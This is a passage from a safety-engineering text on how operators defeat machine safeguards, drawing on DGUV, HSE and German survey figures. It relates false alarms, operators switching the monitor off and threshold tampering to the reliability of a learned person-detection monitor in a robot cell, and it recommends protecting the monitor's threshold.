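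Operators who lose production to needless stops have a reason to disable the system. Safety engineers call this defeating a safeguard, and it is common on ordinary machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* presents a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of their companies' machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. Half said that a superior had known about a case. About a quarter reported an accident caused by defeating, and a similar share reported a near accident.

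An earlier German study of metalworking companies, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), reported expert estimates that 14% of protective equipment was permanently tampered with and 23% temporarily. The later survey gives 39.6% of machines for wood and metal companies. This doesn't suggest an improvement, although the first study counts protective equipment and the later one counts machines. Both rest on estimates rather than inspections. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

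People defeat safeguards most often when something has gone wrong. In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repairs. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for the British safety regulator, similarly found that operators of computer-controlled machine tools defeated interlocks to set up the machine or clear metal chips. People in the robot cell crouch and reach behind equipment during the same kinds of work, so they would be most likely to disable the monitor when the detector was most likely to miss them.

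Operators may also underestimate the danger. Lüken and colleagues found that operators rated the added hazard of a defeated safeguard much lower than inspectors did. A monitor could reinforce this error. In the busier cell, a false-alarm rate of only 5% per approach would produce about 50 false stops for every justified one, so operators would learn that a stop almost never means someone is in danger.

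People seem to defeat protective devices such as light barriers less often than movable guards, however. In the DGUV survey, 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat such devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that these devices generally get in the way less. In the same survey, 72.4% of respondents recommended "intelligent safeguards" against defeating, a category that includes cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. A person detector that ignores pallets could remove a reason for tampering, but a monitor that stops the arm for every reflection would bring it back. Neither survey measured how the number of false stops affects how often people defeat protective devices.

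If operators switch off a monitor with 99% recall for one hour in ten, and misses are equally likely at all times, its average recall falls to 89%. That lowers its coverage from high to low, just as if 10% of the misses were undetectable to it. If operators switch it off mainly during repairs, the loss is greater.

Manufacturers have to anticipate this behaviour. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards*, requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, warns that workers will sooner or later disable safeguards that obstruct production. It recommends involving future operators in the search for such incentives before the design is final,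 and notes that manufacturers can be liable for foreseeable misuse.

A technician can defeat a learned monitor without touching the hardware, by raising the alarm threshold in software and describing the change as tuning. With TRIM as the monitor, lowering recall from 90% to 50% would cut the false-alarm rate from 64% to 24%. Production would improve immediately, but five times as many misses would go uncaught. The threshold therefore needs the same protection as any other safety-related parameter, with access limited to authorised people and a record of each change.
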